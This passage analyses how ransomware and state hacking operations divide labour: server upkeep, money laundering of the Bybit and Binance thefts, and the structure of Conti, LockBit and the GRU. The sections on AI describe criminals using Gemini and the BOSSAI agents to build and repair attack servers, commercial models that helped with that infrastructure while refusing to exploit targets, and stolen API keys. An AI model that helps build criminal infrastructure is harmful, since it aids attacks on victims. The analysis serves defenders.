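The affiliate can send commands into the pump maker's network only while the servers that carry them are working. An infrastructure manager rents those servers, sets them up, and replaces them when they break or a hosting company shuts them down. The manager also registers domains, opens accounts and runs relays, which are machines that pass traffic along so that victims can't see where it started. Operators go to the manager when a tool loses contact with its server during an attack.

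Somebody also has to record which servers are in use, what each is for and when the next payment is due. In Conti's leaked chats, Krebs on Security (2022) found that messages about overdue bills for servers and domains appeared several times a week. In November 2021, an employee called Carter wrote that the group had run out of bitcoin and still had to pay for four new servers, three VPN subscriptions and 22 renewals. The group had earlier forgotten to pay for a domain, and Carter thought it had probably lost control of infected machines as a result, each of which could have led to a ransom.

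### Developers, managers and hosting firms

A developer writes the program that controls infected machines, and the infrastructure manager installs it on rented servers and keeps it reachable. The manager's work lasts as long as the campaign, while the developer can move on after finishing a version. The hosting firm that rents out the servers may not know what its customer does with them, though some firms, known as bulletproof hosts, knowingly serve criminals. With an ordinary firm, avoiding a ban is a large part of the manager's job.

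Upkeep can become more valuable than code, as it did with Zeus, a program that stole bank logins. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, recounts how Zeus's sellers charged several thousand dollars a copy from 2007. Then the source code leaked, so nobody needed to buy the program. Many criminals still couldn't make it work, so others began charging them a monthly fee to configure and maintain it. If AI makes malware almost free, the same could happen again, unless AI also takes over the upkeep.

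### The study of boring work

For a 2020 study, Collier and colleagues held eleven interviews with people who ran booters, services that charge a fee to flood a website or a rival gamer's connection with traffic until it goes offline. They also searched an archive of 25 forums and chat sites with more than 70 million posts, some dating back to 2002.

Booter staff said they spent most of their time on support and maintenance. The largest booters rented dozens of servers, all of which needed configuring and repairing. Customers complained when payments failed or when they didn't understand the service. On criminal forums, moderators read huge numbers of posts by hand, often for about $20 a month.

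The work brought little status, since users mostly noticed it when something broke. It also taught people little that would help them get a better job. After almost a year of scanning for machines to misuse and filtering the results, one booter provider lost all motivation and left.

According to the study, such departures can damage a whole service, because few competent people are willing to manage servers. When one leaves, the booter may become unreliable and lose its customers. The researchers therefore suggest that police should try to make the job even duller. Taking down a website creates tedious work for whoever has to rebuild it, even if the site reappears the next day. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, the researchers' later summary of their work, says that people leave cybercrime far more often through burnout than through the justice system.

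The evidence that the work is dull is stronger than the evidence that dullness weakens the services. The interviewees responded to requests posted on booters' websites and chat channels, and they worked in a cheap, low-skilled market. The researchers also looked for hidden work because their theory of infrastructure emphasizes it, which may have made it more prominent in their results. An angry reply, CISO Platform's *Misunderstanding the economic factors of cybercrime*, questions whether people become cybercriminals for the excitement at all. If they do it for money, they may stay in a dull job that pays well.

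Conti's low-level staff complained of monotony and quit often, but most employees also earned only $1,000 to $2,000 a month while the leaders made far more, so the case doesn't show whether people left because of boredom or pay. Burnout may do less damage in a military unit, where an officer can't resign as easily as a booter's administrator can.

Boredom can also push people toward worse crimes. Collier and colleagues cite Marcus Hutchins, who ran a hosting service and botnets (networks of infected machines under one person's control). He grew tired of "whiny customers", gave both up and concentrated on writing malware, which he enjoyed more. He later turned to legitimate security work. The researchers consider him an exception because few people who run such infrastructure have his skill.

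### Six minutes, or two hours and forty

According to the study, criminals had not automated this work because most administrators lacked the technical skill and because the companies they relied on kept banning them, which forced them to improvise. A language model can now supply much of that skill.

Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used Google's Gemini model to run a small botnet of eight computers in a dental clinic. The security firm obtained 200 logs of his sessions from March and April 2026. When security software began blocking the old connections, he told the model to study his notes on moving to a new server. Gemini set up the server, fixed the errors and had everything running in six minutes.

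But none of the clinic's computers had connected. The model reported this at 14:20, when the man came back from a break, and by 15:12 it had found that traffic was still going to both the old server and the new one. He had to shut down the old server himself. At 15:22 the model confirmed that all the computers had reconnected, two hours and 40 minutes after the start.

That is still quick, and the man did none of the debugging. However, the six minutes cover only starting a server, and the operator inside a network needs one that works. The botnet was also tiny. Someone who manages dozens of servers for several colleagues has to remember which of them a change will affect, and this test did not require that.

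In another job in the logs, the model lost track of what it was doing while trying to use stolen passwords to get into a company. This happened because the session had outgrown the model's context, which is the text it can take into account at one time. An agent that manages servers throughout a long campaign will eventually reach this limit.

The criminal partly solved this problem by having the model write down how the old system worked. Three text files, four pages when printed, held what a new session needed to rebuild the operation. An agent can restart from such notes without any other memory, but only if they are correct. If a server is missing from the notes, the next session will have no record that it should be renewed, moved or shut down.

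The burnout argument therefore doesn't apply to agents in its original form. Repeated takedowns frustrate people but don't wear down an agent. Trend Micro concludes that takedowns still work but matter less when attackers can rebuild in minutes. A takedown still interrupts the attack, and somebody has to find another server to rent. The person in charge can also get bored, perhaps more easily if the remaining work is mostly checking what the agent has done.

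AI agents' mistakes may help defenders more than human administrators' burnout has. In a campaign that Unit 42 analyzed in July 2026, a Chinese-speaking attacker gave an agent one instruction and left it to work. The agent started a file server in its own home directory, which exposed its records and gave researchers an unusually complete view of the operation, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*. A bored administrator might have done less work, but probably wouldn't have exposed the records.

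### Sharing one team

A group that rents capacity from others doesn't need its own infrastructure team. Collier and colleagues found that a few large services tended to grow while smaller ones resold their capacity, because good managers are scarce and one team can serve many customers. One booter provider said he couldn't count on his fingers and toes how many others relied on his service. Groups with different or even conflicting aims can share the same machines.

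Suppose five gangs each run their own servers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of losing them in any month. If the losses are independent, all five will lose their servers in the same month about once in 100,000 months. Now suppose they all rely on one better team, whose servers have a 4 per cent chance of going down in any month. Each gang is less than half as likely to lose its servers, but all five go down together about once every two years.

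A mistake can also reveal that the customers are connected, as the GRU's shared payment account linked its phishing to its leak site. More recently, researchers connected a server used against Thailand's Ministry of Finance to machines in Malaysia and Hong Kong because all three shared digital certificates, which identify a server to those who connect to it. PCrisk's *AI Agents Are Now Running Cyberattacks Unsupervised* does not establish that different groups used those machines, but if they did, reusing a certificate would have exposed them all.

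Customers can also endanger the team they share. Another booter provider, who got 70 per cent of his attack capacity from other services, said he would send the police to his suppliers if they came. This risk is one reason infrastructure teams make rules. Some booters forbid attacks on schools, and some drug markets ban fentanyl, partly because of the attention it attracts. Enforcing these rules gives administrators more work, because they have to read complaints and review users' activity.

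### BOSSAI

The clearest recent attempt to give infrastructure work to AI agents is a system called BOSSAI. *BOSSAI*, a report published by the security company Acronis on 4 November 2026, describes one operator who used 12 agents against organizations in 11 countries. The operator collected data from organizations in three of those countries, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). In Thailand, the agents found 489 targets at 45 universities and took data from three universities.

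The operator had connected more than ten AI models to scanning and attack tools, and gave the models tasks through the chat apps WeChat and LINE. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* adds that reusable instructions carried procedures and details about targets from one campaign to the next. The Russian-speaking criminal's text files served the same purpose. An Acronis press release (2026) lists infrastructure management, reconnaissance and exploitation among the agents' tasks.

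Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that commercial models helped build the infrastructure but refused to look for vulnerabilities or exploit them. Setting up a server for a gang involves much the same commands as setting one up for a shop, so the request gives a model little reason to refuse. Infrastructure may therefore be one of the easier jobs to hand to a commercial model, even if its safeguards work well against more obviously malicious requests.

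For the attacks, the operator had to use weaker models on rented hardware, and the models made many mistakes. The agents didn't communicate with one another, so the operator coordinated their work, which is a manager's job and probably took a good deal of time.

Acronis concludes that one person can now run a campaign that once needed a whole team. BOSSAI supports this for the number of targets and the variety of tasks, but not for how well the system was maintained. Acronis found the system through a misconfigured development server that held more than 90,000 files, including chat histories, attack tools and victims' data. Whether the operator or an agent made the error, nobody caught it. Because one person ran everything from one place, the mistake exposed campaigns in several countries at once, much as it would have if several gangs had shared the server.

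### Access to models

When a campaign depends on AI agents, the infrastructure manager also has to obtain accounts or API keys for commercial models, or computing power to run open ones. The manager needs replacements ready, because the campaign stops if the AI company closes its account, just as it does if the hosting firm shuts down its server.

Paying for a model can be inexpensive, since the Cairn hacker's whole campaign cost an estimated $5,000. But a paid account can lead investigators to the customer, and the company can see what the customer asks. With a stolen key, the account and the bill are in someone else's name. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) reports that criminals now collect keys to services from Anthropic, OpenAI and others on a large scale.

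Mandiant responded to several such thefts in 2026. According to its figures, reported in TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, thieves ran up bills of more than $100,000 a day for the victims, and the worst losses reached $1 million before the victims regained control. The figures don't show how much of the stolen capacity was used for hacking, since people can use a cheap model for anything.

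A victim is likely to notice a bill of that size, so stolen access probably doesn't last long and the manager has to keep finding more. Underground shops known as LLM Mixers resell stolen access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. At those rates, the 1.4 billion tokens that Vapor Panda's planners processed in one intrusion would cost $140 to $35,000. One seller, APIMart, charges five times as much once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. An agent that rereads a long record at every step could easily pass that limit, so a manager who buys there has another reason to keep the notes short.

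## Money launderers

The pump maker pays $400,000 in bitcoin to an address the gang controls. The gang can rent servers with it, as Conti did, but most landlords and car dealers want ordinary money.

Bitcoin payments go into a blockchain, a record that anyone can read. It shows addresses instead of names, but the pump maker can tell the police which address it paid, and investigators can follow the coins from there. If the coins reach an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency, the exchange may lock the account and ask its owner where the coins came from.

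Thieves who take a mixture of coins try to convert it quickly into bitcoin or ether, the coin of the Ethereum blockchain, because neither has an issuer who could freeze it. A stablecoin is a token that a company promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and the company can typically freeze it at any address.

Thefts from exchanges require laundering on a far larger scale than ransoms do. The FBI attributes two of the largest, from Bybit in February 2025 and Binance in October 2026, to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state-sponsored hacking group.

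### Four jobs between the theft and the cash

| Job | What they do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mover | Splits the coins among many addresses and sends them across blockchains | Issuers freeze the coins first |
| Exchanger | Swaps one coin for another, or mixes different people's coins | Prosecution, or losing honest customers |
| Account holder | Lends or sells an account in a real person's name | Arrest, since the name leads to them |
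| Payout broker | Takes coins and pays ordinary money | Being left with coins that an exchange later freezes |

One organization may do several of these jobs, and an exchanger may not be a company. THORChain, a swap service that both sets of launderers used, runs on about a hundred computers with different operators. By its own account, it neither checks customers' identities nor censors transactions.

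Account holders are known as money mules. *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (Owen and També, 2026) describes two kinds. One sells the login to an account and then cuts contact, which is cheap and leaves the police few messages to find. The other stays in touch with the buyer, which costs more but helps when an exchange asks to see the customer's face. The study, for the British defense institute RUSI, draws on 25 interviews, many with people at exchanges and tracing firms.

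Brokers often trade "over the counter", meaning directly with a customer instead of through an exchange's public market. Some keep cash in several currencies, so the thief or an associate can collect banknotes without a bank transfer.

The thieves can pay launderers for each service or sell them the coins outright. Michael Barnhart, who studies North Korean hackers at the security firm DTEX, says TraderTraitor quickly passes its loot to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the whole risk of the coins being frozen, he says (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

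### Bybit: $1.5 billion in about seven months

The Bybit thieves took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, on 21 February 2025. Within days, the FBI reported in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) that they were spreading bitcoin and other coins across thousands of addresses on several blockchains. The bureau expected them to launder the coins further and eventually exchange them for ordinary currency.

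The thieves had apparently cashed out all the funds by September. Owen and També cite this finding from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of countries that tracks North Korea's sanctions evasion. The incident-response company ZeroShadow found a network of launderers and traders, many of them Chinese nationals, who worked around the clock. They split some transfers into amounts as small as $30,000 so that no single freeze would cost them much.

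Some of the money probably passed through Binance. Asia Business Daily's *Evidence Suggests Binance Involved in Laundering Over 1 Trillion Won* describes roughly $900 million in stolen ether that reached five Binance accounts while the launderers were using THORChain. Nobody has confirmed who owned them. The head of ChainArgos, a tracing firm, connected the accounts to the theft because he could think of no other source for so much trading.

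The claim that the thieves cashed out everything is hard to check, because a blockchain can show coins reaching a broker but not the broker handing over banknotes. The payouts investigators have described publicly are much smaller than the theft. DL News reports that a partner in Hong Kong helped convert over $100 million linked to Bybit, about 7 per cent of the total, and that Russian brokers cashed out at least $60 million in stolen assets.

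### Binance: what investigators froze and what moved

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, though the tracing firm Elliptic puts the figure at $6.43 billion. Binance replaced the coins from its own funds, so its customers did not bear the loss.

Two days later, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Pyongyang denies it, and President Trump told reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea," according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026). The FBI did not disclose its evidence in the alert. The tracing firms Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs had already connected the stolen coins to earlier North Korean thefts. Their agreement supports the FBI's attribution, although all three read the same public blockchains and could make the same mistake.

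The FBI had seen the thieves converting most of the coins to ether. It expected them to continue through instant swap services and decentralized finance, which uses trading programs that run on a blockchain without a company holding the customer's money. In its alert, the FBI asked the industry to block 628 addresses. Such a list goes out of date quickly, because the launderers used a new wallet about every 25 seconds in the first days. The list also contained no addresses on the Tron blockchain, where the thieves had moved about $628 million.

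Issuers and other companies froze close to $3 billion within the first day, Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports. A freeze stops coins from moving but doesn't return them to their owner. To return them, the American government filed in court on 23 November to take ownership of more than $1.1 billion. By then, the government had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026).

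Courts have much less power over stolen funds that attackers keep in their own wallets. Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion from a court in Abu Dhabi. The order forbids the attackers to move assets held on exchanges, but it can't block transfers from wallets the attackers control, as UA.News reports in *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*.

The launderers moved the unfrozen coins in bursts. By 7 November, they had converted about $175 million in other coins into some 2,300 bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). From 17 November, they moved 488,000 ether, worth about $830 million, out of their main reserves. They then began putting much more of their bitcoin through coinjoins, transactions that combine different people's coins so that outsiders can't easily tell who owns which.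 They had mixed at least 2,310 bitcoin by 20 November and at least 6,330, worth $389 million, within another week, according to Infobae's *Hackers norcoreanos usan plataformas cripto poco conocidas para lavar parte de los* (2026).

After mixing, the launderers need a broker or another service to turn the coins into cash. Elliptic thinks they have not yet cashed out the vast majority. But its totals for 20 November, reported in The Block's *Binance hack laundering ramps up as $149 million in bitcoin mixed through* (2026), were $2.85 billion in frozen assets and $2.35 billion in wallets linked to the theft, which leaves over $1.2 billion of the original sum unexplained. Lower prices must account for some of that gap, and mixed coins that investigators can no longer trace may account for more of it.

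Waiting has cost the thieves a lot of money. Elliptic's figures imply that the price of a bitcoin fell 15 per cent in two weeks, from about $76,000 on 7 November to $64,500. The thieves had also stolen some $1.48 billion directly in bitcoin, which they left untouched. A fall of that size would have cost them more than $200 million on those coins alone.

It is unclear who now holds the money. If Barnhart is right, people who think they are watching North Koreans are mostly watching Chinese launderers. In late November, Elliptic believed the hackers still controlled most of the money. The mixing was increasingly concentrated in particular hours of the day. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought this might mean the hackers were handing the money over to launderers in China, but he did not consider the timing conclusive. Barnhart and Elliptic could both be partly right if the thieves sell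 the coins in batches.

### An invented theft, from the coins to the cash

Suppose a group steals $100 million in mixed cryptocurrency. Issuers freeze 45 per cent, about the same share as in the Binance case. Moving and swapping the rest costs 10 per cent. The group then sells what is left to a laundering network at 20 per cent below market value.

| Stage | Loss | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | – | $100 million |
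| Issuers freeze 45% | $45 million | $55 million |
| Fees and bad prices take 10% | $5.5 million | $49.5 million |
| Network buys at a 20% discount | $9.9 million | $39.6 million |

The 20 per cent is invented, but the cost of moving the coins comes from the Binance theft. The independent analyst SomaXBT studied the coins stolen on Tron, where the issuer Tether froze $378.7 million. The thieves moved about $242 million of the rest within two days and lost $22 million, or 9 per cent, to fees and bad prices, according to The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026). They lost about 12 per cent on the part that went through THORChain.

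Little of this loss went to THORChain. TRM Labs estimates that the service earned at most $1 million from the theft, while more than $600 million passed through it, so its fees were probably below 0.2 per cent. Most of the loss probably came from slippage, which happens when someone sells so much at once that the price drops before the sale is finished.

Thieves can sensibly accept such losses to avoid a freeze. If the invented group moved faster, issuers might freeze only $35 million, while the cost of moving the rest doubled to 20 per cent. The group would keep $41.6 million instead of $39.6 million.

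The network paid $39.6 million for coins worth $49.5 million, and it still has to cash them out. Suppose mules, brokers and couriers take 10 per cent of whatever gets through. If exchanges freeze 5 per cent of the coins on the way, the network makes $2.7 million. If they freeze 15 per cent, it loses $1.7 million. In general, with a discount *d* and cash-out costs *c*, it breaks even when exchanges freeze a share *p* of the coins such that

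(1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*) = 1 − *d*.

Here *p* is about 11 per cent. The thieves receive the same amount either way because they sold for a lump sum. If they had agreed to give the network 20 per cent of whatever money got through, a 15 per cent freeze would have cut their proceeds to $33.7 million.

### Chinese-language networks

Many of the businesses that turn stolen cryptocurrency into cash serve Chinese speakers in Southeast Asia. The best documented belonged to the Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. Its payment company, Huione Pay, had branches across Cambodia where customers could exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Huione Guarantee, also associated with the group, was a Telegram marketplace where merchants advertised laundering and other services.

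Staff at such "guarantee marketplaces" can act as guarantors in private deals, as forum administrators do when brokers sell logins. Elliptic traced some of the coins stolen from the exchange WazirX to private deals at Huione Guarantee and a rival, Xinbi. North Korea's launderers could therefore trade with strangers without first earning their trust.

These businesses seem to make most of their money from other criminals, especially online scammers. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, found that more than $408 million went from Huione to customers' accounts at Binance between July 2024 and July 2025, and at least $226 million to accounts at another exchange, OKX. By comparison, the U.S. Treasury's financial crime office accused Huione Pay of helping to launder $37.6 million stolen from exchanges. The figures cover different activities and perhaps different periods, but they suggest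 North Korea was one customer among many.

The networks' prices are harder to establish. Owen and També report that some buyers take stolen coins at a discount, but they don't say how large it is. Outsiders also don't know the terms of the private deals that Elliptic traced. The discount probably varies with how recent the theft was and how many people are looking for the coins.

The growth of money launderers' business is also easier to infer than to measure. In 2020, American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with laundering over $100 million from an exchange hack. In 2025, launderers reportedly cashed out roughly 15 times as much from the Bybit hack alone. Demand for laundering has also grown. Chainalysis estimates that the average loss in a suspected North Korean hack was $50 million in 2021 and $185 million in 2026.

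Closing one business does not seem to have stopped the trade. Launderers were still cashing out the Bybit money when Telegram removed Huione Guarantee in May 2025, and they reportedly finished by September. In December, Cambodia's central bank announced the liquidation of Huione Pay.

### Why thieves can't do it all themselves

To cash out a billion dollars in bitcoin, a thief needs buyers with a billion dollars in ordinary money. The Bybit launderers cashed out an average of about $210 million a month. At that rate, it would take 16 months to sell the roughly $3.4 billion from Binance that nobody had frozen. Howcroft's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* reports that Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told Reuters the laundering could take months or even years. Redbord added that even a fraction of the money would be a windfall for Pyongyang, since the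 whole theft was worth about a sixth of North Korea's annual economic output.

Large networks can find buyers more easily because they already handle other people's money. A broker who has collected cash from one customer can use it to pay another for coins. Mixing stolen coins with the proceeds of scams also makes the money harder to trace, and investigators may no longer be able to tell which coins belong to North Korea.

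The thieves also need accounts in other people's names, because exchanges and banks check identities and sanctions bar North Koreans from most of them. Exchange staff told Owen and També that these account holders, known as mules, are mainly Filipinos, Indonesians or Chinese. In one case, a customer using an Indonesian woman's account complained in Korean about a delayed payment. In another, North Koreans had paid a woman in the Philippines to pass the identity checks, and she pressed the exchange to release the money.

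ZeroShadow's investigators said that mules who learn they are working for North Korea usually want to quit. The police can also arrest mules, couriers and brokers, each of whom knows something about whoever hired them. Hackers in Pyongyang are largely safe from arrest, so they have good reason to pay others to take this risk.

### What software does already

Launderers have used software to move stolen coins for years. American prosecutors described hundreds of automated transactions in a laundering operation in 2018, long before language models could use tools. The Binance launderers made more than 40,000 transactions in under four days and about 90,000 by late November. According to Pierce Vaughn of Chainalysis, they had prepared the procedure so that money arriving in a wallet triggered the next step.

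Some people suspected that AI agents were involved. Elliptic rejected the idea in early November, writing that "nothing we have seen shows an AI agent making decisions", as quoted in The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026). Robinson thought people were probably overseeing ordinary automation. Investigators see only the transactions, so they might not detect an agent used to plan the routes. Still, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record provides no evidence that an agent can launder large sums.

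If a prepared plan fails, an agent could compare the services still working and choose another route. On 31 October, for example, a technical fault led THORChain to pause most of its swaps, which stopped the launderers.

Launderers may already be using language models to write some of their messages to exchanges. They used to give up after an exchange refused a refund. Owen and També report that an exchange may now receive 50 to 70 messages about one frozen payment, in elaborate and correct English that may come from a writing tool. The messages put pressure on the exchange's staff but don't prove where the money came from.

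AI could also replace some mules. An expert told Owen and También that if an account's seller has disappeared, the buyer can pass an exchange's live face check only by using a deepfake, an artificial video or voice that imitates a real person. North Korean hackers already use deepfakes in online meetings to steal cryptocurrency. One such campaign took more than $400 million over 18 months, according to The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen in* (2026). Passing an exchange's face check is a different task, but it requires some of the same skills.

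A deepfake still can't collect banknotes or carry them to a bank. The broker supplying them also needs a reason to believe that the cryptocurrency is real and that the customer won't cause trouble. An AI agent might negotiate the price, but a person has to own the cash and risk prison.

Some expenses can be paid directly in cryptocurrency, without a broker to exchange it. North Koreans, for example, used cryptocurrency to recruit a South Korean officer. A campaign that needed only servers and AI models could cover some of its costs this way. But a government that wants to buy goods from suppliers who don't accept bitcoin still needs someone to change the money.

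## How state units, criminal firms and markets hold the roles together

At least six people have worked on the attack on the pump maker by the time a launderer gets the money, and most have never met. The developers draw salaries, the broker sold the login for a fixed price, and the affiliate keeps a share of the ransom. A spy service could instead have employed all of them and given them orders.

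### How finely to divide the work

Workers usually produce more when they specialize in a few skills, but someone has to coordinate their work. Becker and Murphy's *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992) argues that coordination costs and the amount of general knowledge limit specialization more often than the size of the market does. Economists had traditionally emphasized market size because a specialist needs enough customers.

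A simple version of the trade-off gives the output per worker, *y*, in a team of *n* specialists:

*y* = *A* · *n*^θ − λ · *n*^β

The first term is each worker's output before coordination costs, and it rises with *n* because everyone can specialize more. The second term is the cost of coordination. If β is greater than θ, this cost eventually grows faster than the benefit.

One more specialist raises the first term by about θ*A* · *n*^(θ−1) and the second by about βλ · *n*^(β−1). The best team size is where the two are equal:

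best *n* = (θ*A* / βλ)^(1/(β−θ))

Suppose *A* is 10, θ is ½, and λ and β are both 1, with output measured in thousands of dollars a month. A β of 1 suits a team in which everyone has to keep in touch with everyone else, because each member's number of contacts grows linearly with team size. The best size is then 5², or 25 members.

| Specialists | Output before coordination | Coordination cost | Output per worker |
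|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 16 | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 36 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for a hacking group. In this example, a team somewhat too large or too small loses little, but one four times too large can lose everything. If coordination took half as much effort, the best team would have 100 members, and each would produce twice as much.

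At the original costs, a boss with 100 workers would do better to split them into four teams of 25. This works only if the teams rarely depend on one another, and someone still has to decide which team attacks which victim.

### Hire a colleague or pay a stranger

Specialists can work together without having the same employer. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase objected that economists gave an incomplete picture when they described prices as directing everyone's work. Inside a company, according to The Economist's summary of his argument, an employee changes departments because a manager orders it, not because the other department pays more.

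According to Essential Scholars (2023), Coase argued that firms exist to reduce transaction costs, the costs of using the market, such as negotiating with a seller and enforcing the deal. But a manager finds it harder to direct people as their number grows. Dourado writes in *The Nature of the Firm* that a firm stops growing when directing one more worker costs as much as buying the same work outside.

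How often a group needs a skill also affects whether it employs its own specialist. *The Equilibrium Organization of Labor* gives the example of landlords. The owner of a single building doesn't need a full-time electrician, but a university with many buildings usually employs its own.

A group can employ someone for *w* a month or hire an outsider for *p* per job, plus *t* each time to find and check the outsider. Hiring outsiders is cheaper if the group needs fewer than *w* / (*p* + *t*) jobs a month. With invented prices of $2,000 a month for a malware tester and $150 plus $50 for each outside test, the limit is ten tests a month. Krebs on Security found that a manager at Conti told a new tester to repeat the checks about every four hours because Microsoft updated its antivirus software that often. That is two rounds in an eight-hour shift, or about 44 a month, which would cost $8,800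 at the invented outside price, so Conti had good reason to employ testers.

Crime makes buying riskier because no court will enforce the deal, and it makes employing people riskier because each employee learns something the police could use. Coase's theory therefore doesn't settle whether criminal firms should be larger or smaller than legal ones. It does help explain why criminals buy logins, which are standardized and easy to check, more readily than two years of careful work inside a ministry's network.

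### Conti, a criminal firm

In February 2022, Conti declared its support for the Russian government, and a Ukrainian security researcher leaked its internal chats. *Money Over Morals* analyzes 168,624 messages from 463 aliases on the group's main chat server.

Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022) describes Conti's recruiters, coders, testers, crypters, server administrators, reverse engineers, hackers, researchers and negotiators. The researchers and negotiators worked together to estimate what a victim could pay. A leader called Stern set Conti's direction and paid many of the salaries himself. Below him, Target managed the hackers and the physical offices, Bentley managed the testers and crypters, and Mango handled hiring, pay and disagreements between coders and the people who infected victims' machines.

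Mango once sent Stern this monthly budget:

| Team | People | Salaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| New team | 3, one not yet started | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| Reverse engineers | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Researchers on victims | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

Reverse engineering takes years to learn, yet the reverse engineers cost less on average than the people who looked up companies. Some of the engineers may have been trainees or worked part-time.

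The size of the whole group is unclear. Mango counted 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 on salary twelve days later. The bitcoin addresses that *Money Over Morals* labels as salary addresses received $21.9 million. If all of that was pay for the 20 months the chats cover, it would average about $1.1 million a month, enough for some 600 people at the average pay from Mango's figures. But the addresses may also have received other money, and a few members earned far more than the rest. The researchers linked one manager, Tramp, to $1.2 million.

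Conti's recruiters searched ordinary Russian job sites. Stern forbade them to leave traces of developer jobs there, so they bought software that gave them unauthorized access to a site's CVs and emailed candidates. They also contacted people who had answered a rival gang's advertisement. A recruiter removed the candidate's name from the CV and relayed questions between the candidate and the future boss, so that the boss wouldn't learn the candidate's identity. This slowed hiring, and a boss could sometimes identify the candidate anyway by searching for past jobs.

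Some employees didn't know they were working for criminals. A programmer called Zulas had probably written part of Trickbot, malware that Conti used to get into networks, but his manager told him his code was for analyzing advertisements. Stern explained that a coder might work on one module without understanding the whole project. When the coder found out, Conti offered a raise.

Pay depended on the job. Coders received wages, and managers fined them for poor work. The fines paid for an employee-of-the-month award worth half a month's salary. Negotiators and the researchers who helped them got 0.5 to 1 per cent of the ransom, so a $400,000 payment would have earned a negotiator $2,000 to $4,000, about as much as a coder made in one or two months.

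Even with managers, wages and fines, Conti did not fully control its members. It had a rule against attacking hospitals, yet in May 2021 it attacked Ireland's health service, which needed more than four months to restore its systems. In the chats, one of the main developers reminded a man called Pin of the rule. Pin, who may have been an affiliate, argued that his victim was only a sports treatment center with no resuscitation unit.

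High turnover added to the recruiters' work. Low-level employees often burned out, competitors approached some of the leading members, and managers repeatedly fired many people at once after security breaches. In May 2021, Stern wanted to hire another 100 people.

The leak leaves much of the organization unexplained. *Money Over Morals* assigns roles only to the 50 most connected aliases. Some messages were encrypted, and negotiations took place on a separate system. The study found $77.9 million in income and $31.2 million in expenses. The difference isn't profit, since affiliates took much of the income and Chainalysis estimated Conti's ransoms at $180 million in 2021 alone. Researchers also disagree about what the name Buza refers to. Krebs on Security took it to mean the malware service Emotet, with more than 50 coders of its own, while the other two studies describe Buza as a manager.

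### LockBit and its affiliates

LockBit's affiliates work for themselves. The core team gives them the ransomware, a control panel and the tools that unlock victims' files. Affiliates break in and negotiate, but they still depend on the core team after the victim has paid. *Inside LockBit* lists waiting for the technical team's unlocking tool among the ten most common topics in the attackers' messages.

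The leaked panel had 75 users. The administrator had labeled 62 of them newbies, five verified, four pentesters (people who break into networks), one a scammer and one "ru target". The other two had no label. With so few verified users, LockBit may have trusted only a handful of affiliates, but the study does not say how users became verified.

Newcomers could join a lower tier of LockBit for $777. Only 12 of the 2,338 bitcoin addresses LockBit had created for this program had received money, though applicants could also pay in Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace. If each of the 12 addresses received one fee, the bitcoin payments totaled only about $9,300. The fee may have served mainly to discourage people who just wanted to look around.

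The core team usually took its share of the ransom first. The researchers traced 19 addresses that appeared in the negotiations and had received bitcoin. In 16 cases, 19 to 20 per cent went straight to an address in the core team's database, and most of the rest probably went to the affiliate. This gives the affiliate little chance to lie to the core team about the size of the ransom, a problem that brokers who sell access for a percentage face with their buyers. At Conti, the core team's share varied from 5 to 40 per cent, but 20 per cent was the most common there too.

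The LockBit leak contains little about disputes between affiliates and the core team. It has more on affiliates' disputes with victims, some of whom paid and still couldn't unlock their files. The affiliates blamed security software for interrupting the encryption, or the victims for stopping it.

Two cases were too sensitive for LockBit's affiliates to settle, so they referred both to the group's boss. The victims were a Russian organization and a Russian speaker, and attacks on Russians could lead Russia's security agencies to stop tolerating the whole group. The boss offered free unlocking tools and blamed an infiltrator. The victims said the tools didn't work.

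The core team also couldn't easily keep an affiliate from leaving. One affiliate moved to LockBit from the rival group RansomHub and took stolen data with him, so a company that RansomHub had attacked was puzzled to find itself negotiating with LockBit. LockBit could pause a user's account on the panel, but the affiliate would still have what he had stolen and learned.

### The GRU's chain of command

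The GRU had a more fixed division of labor. In 2018, American prosecutors described its separate departments for intrusions, malware and infrastructure. An officer who needed a tool or a server didn't have to find a seller or agree on a price.
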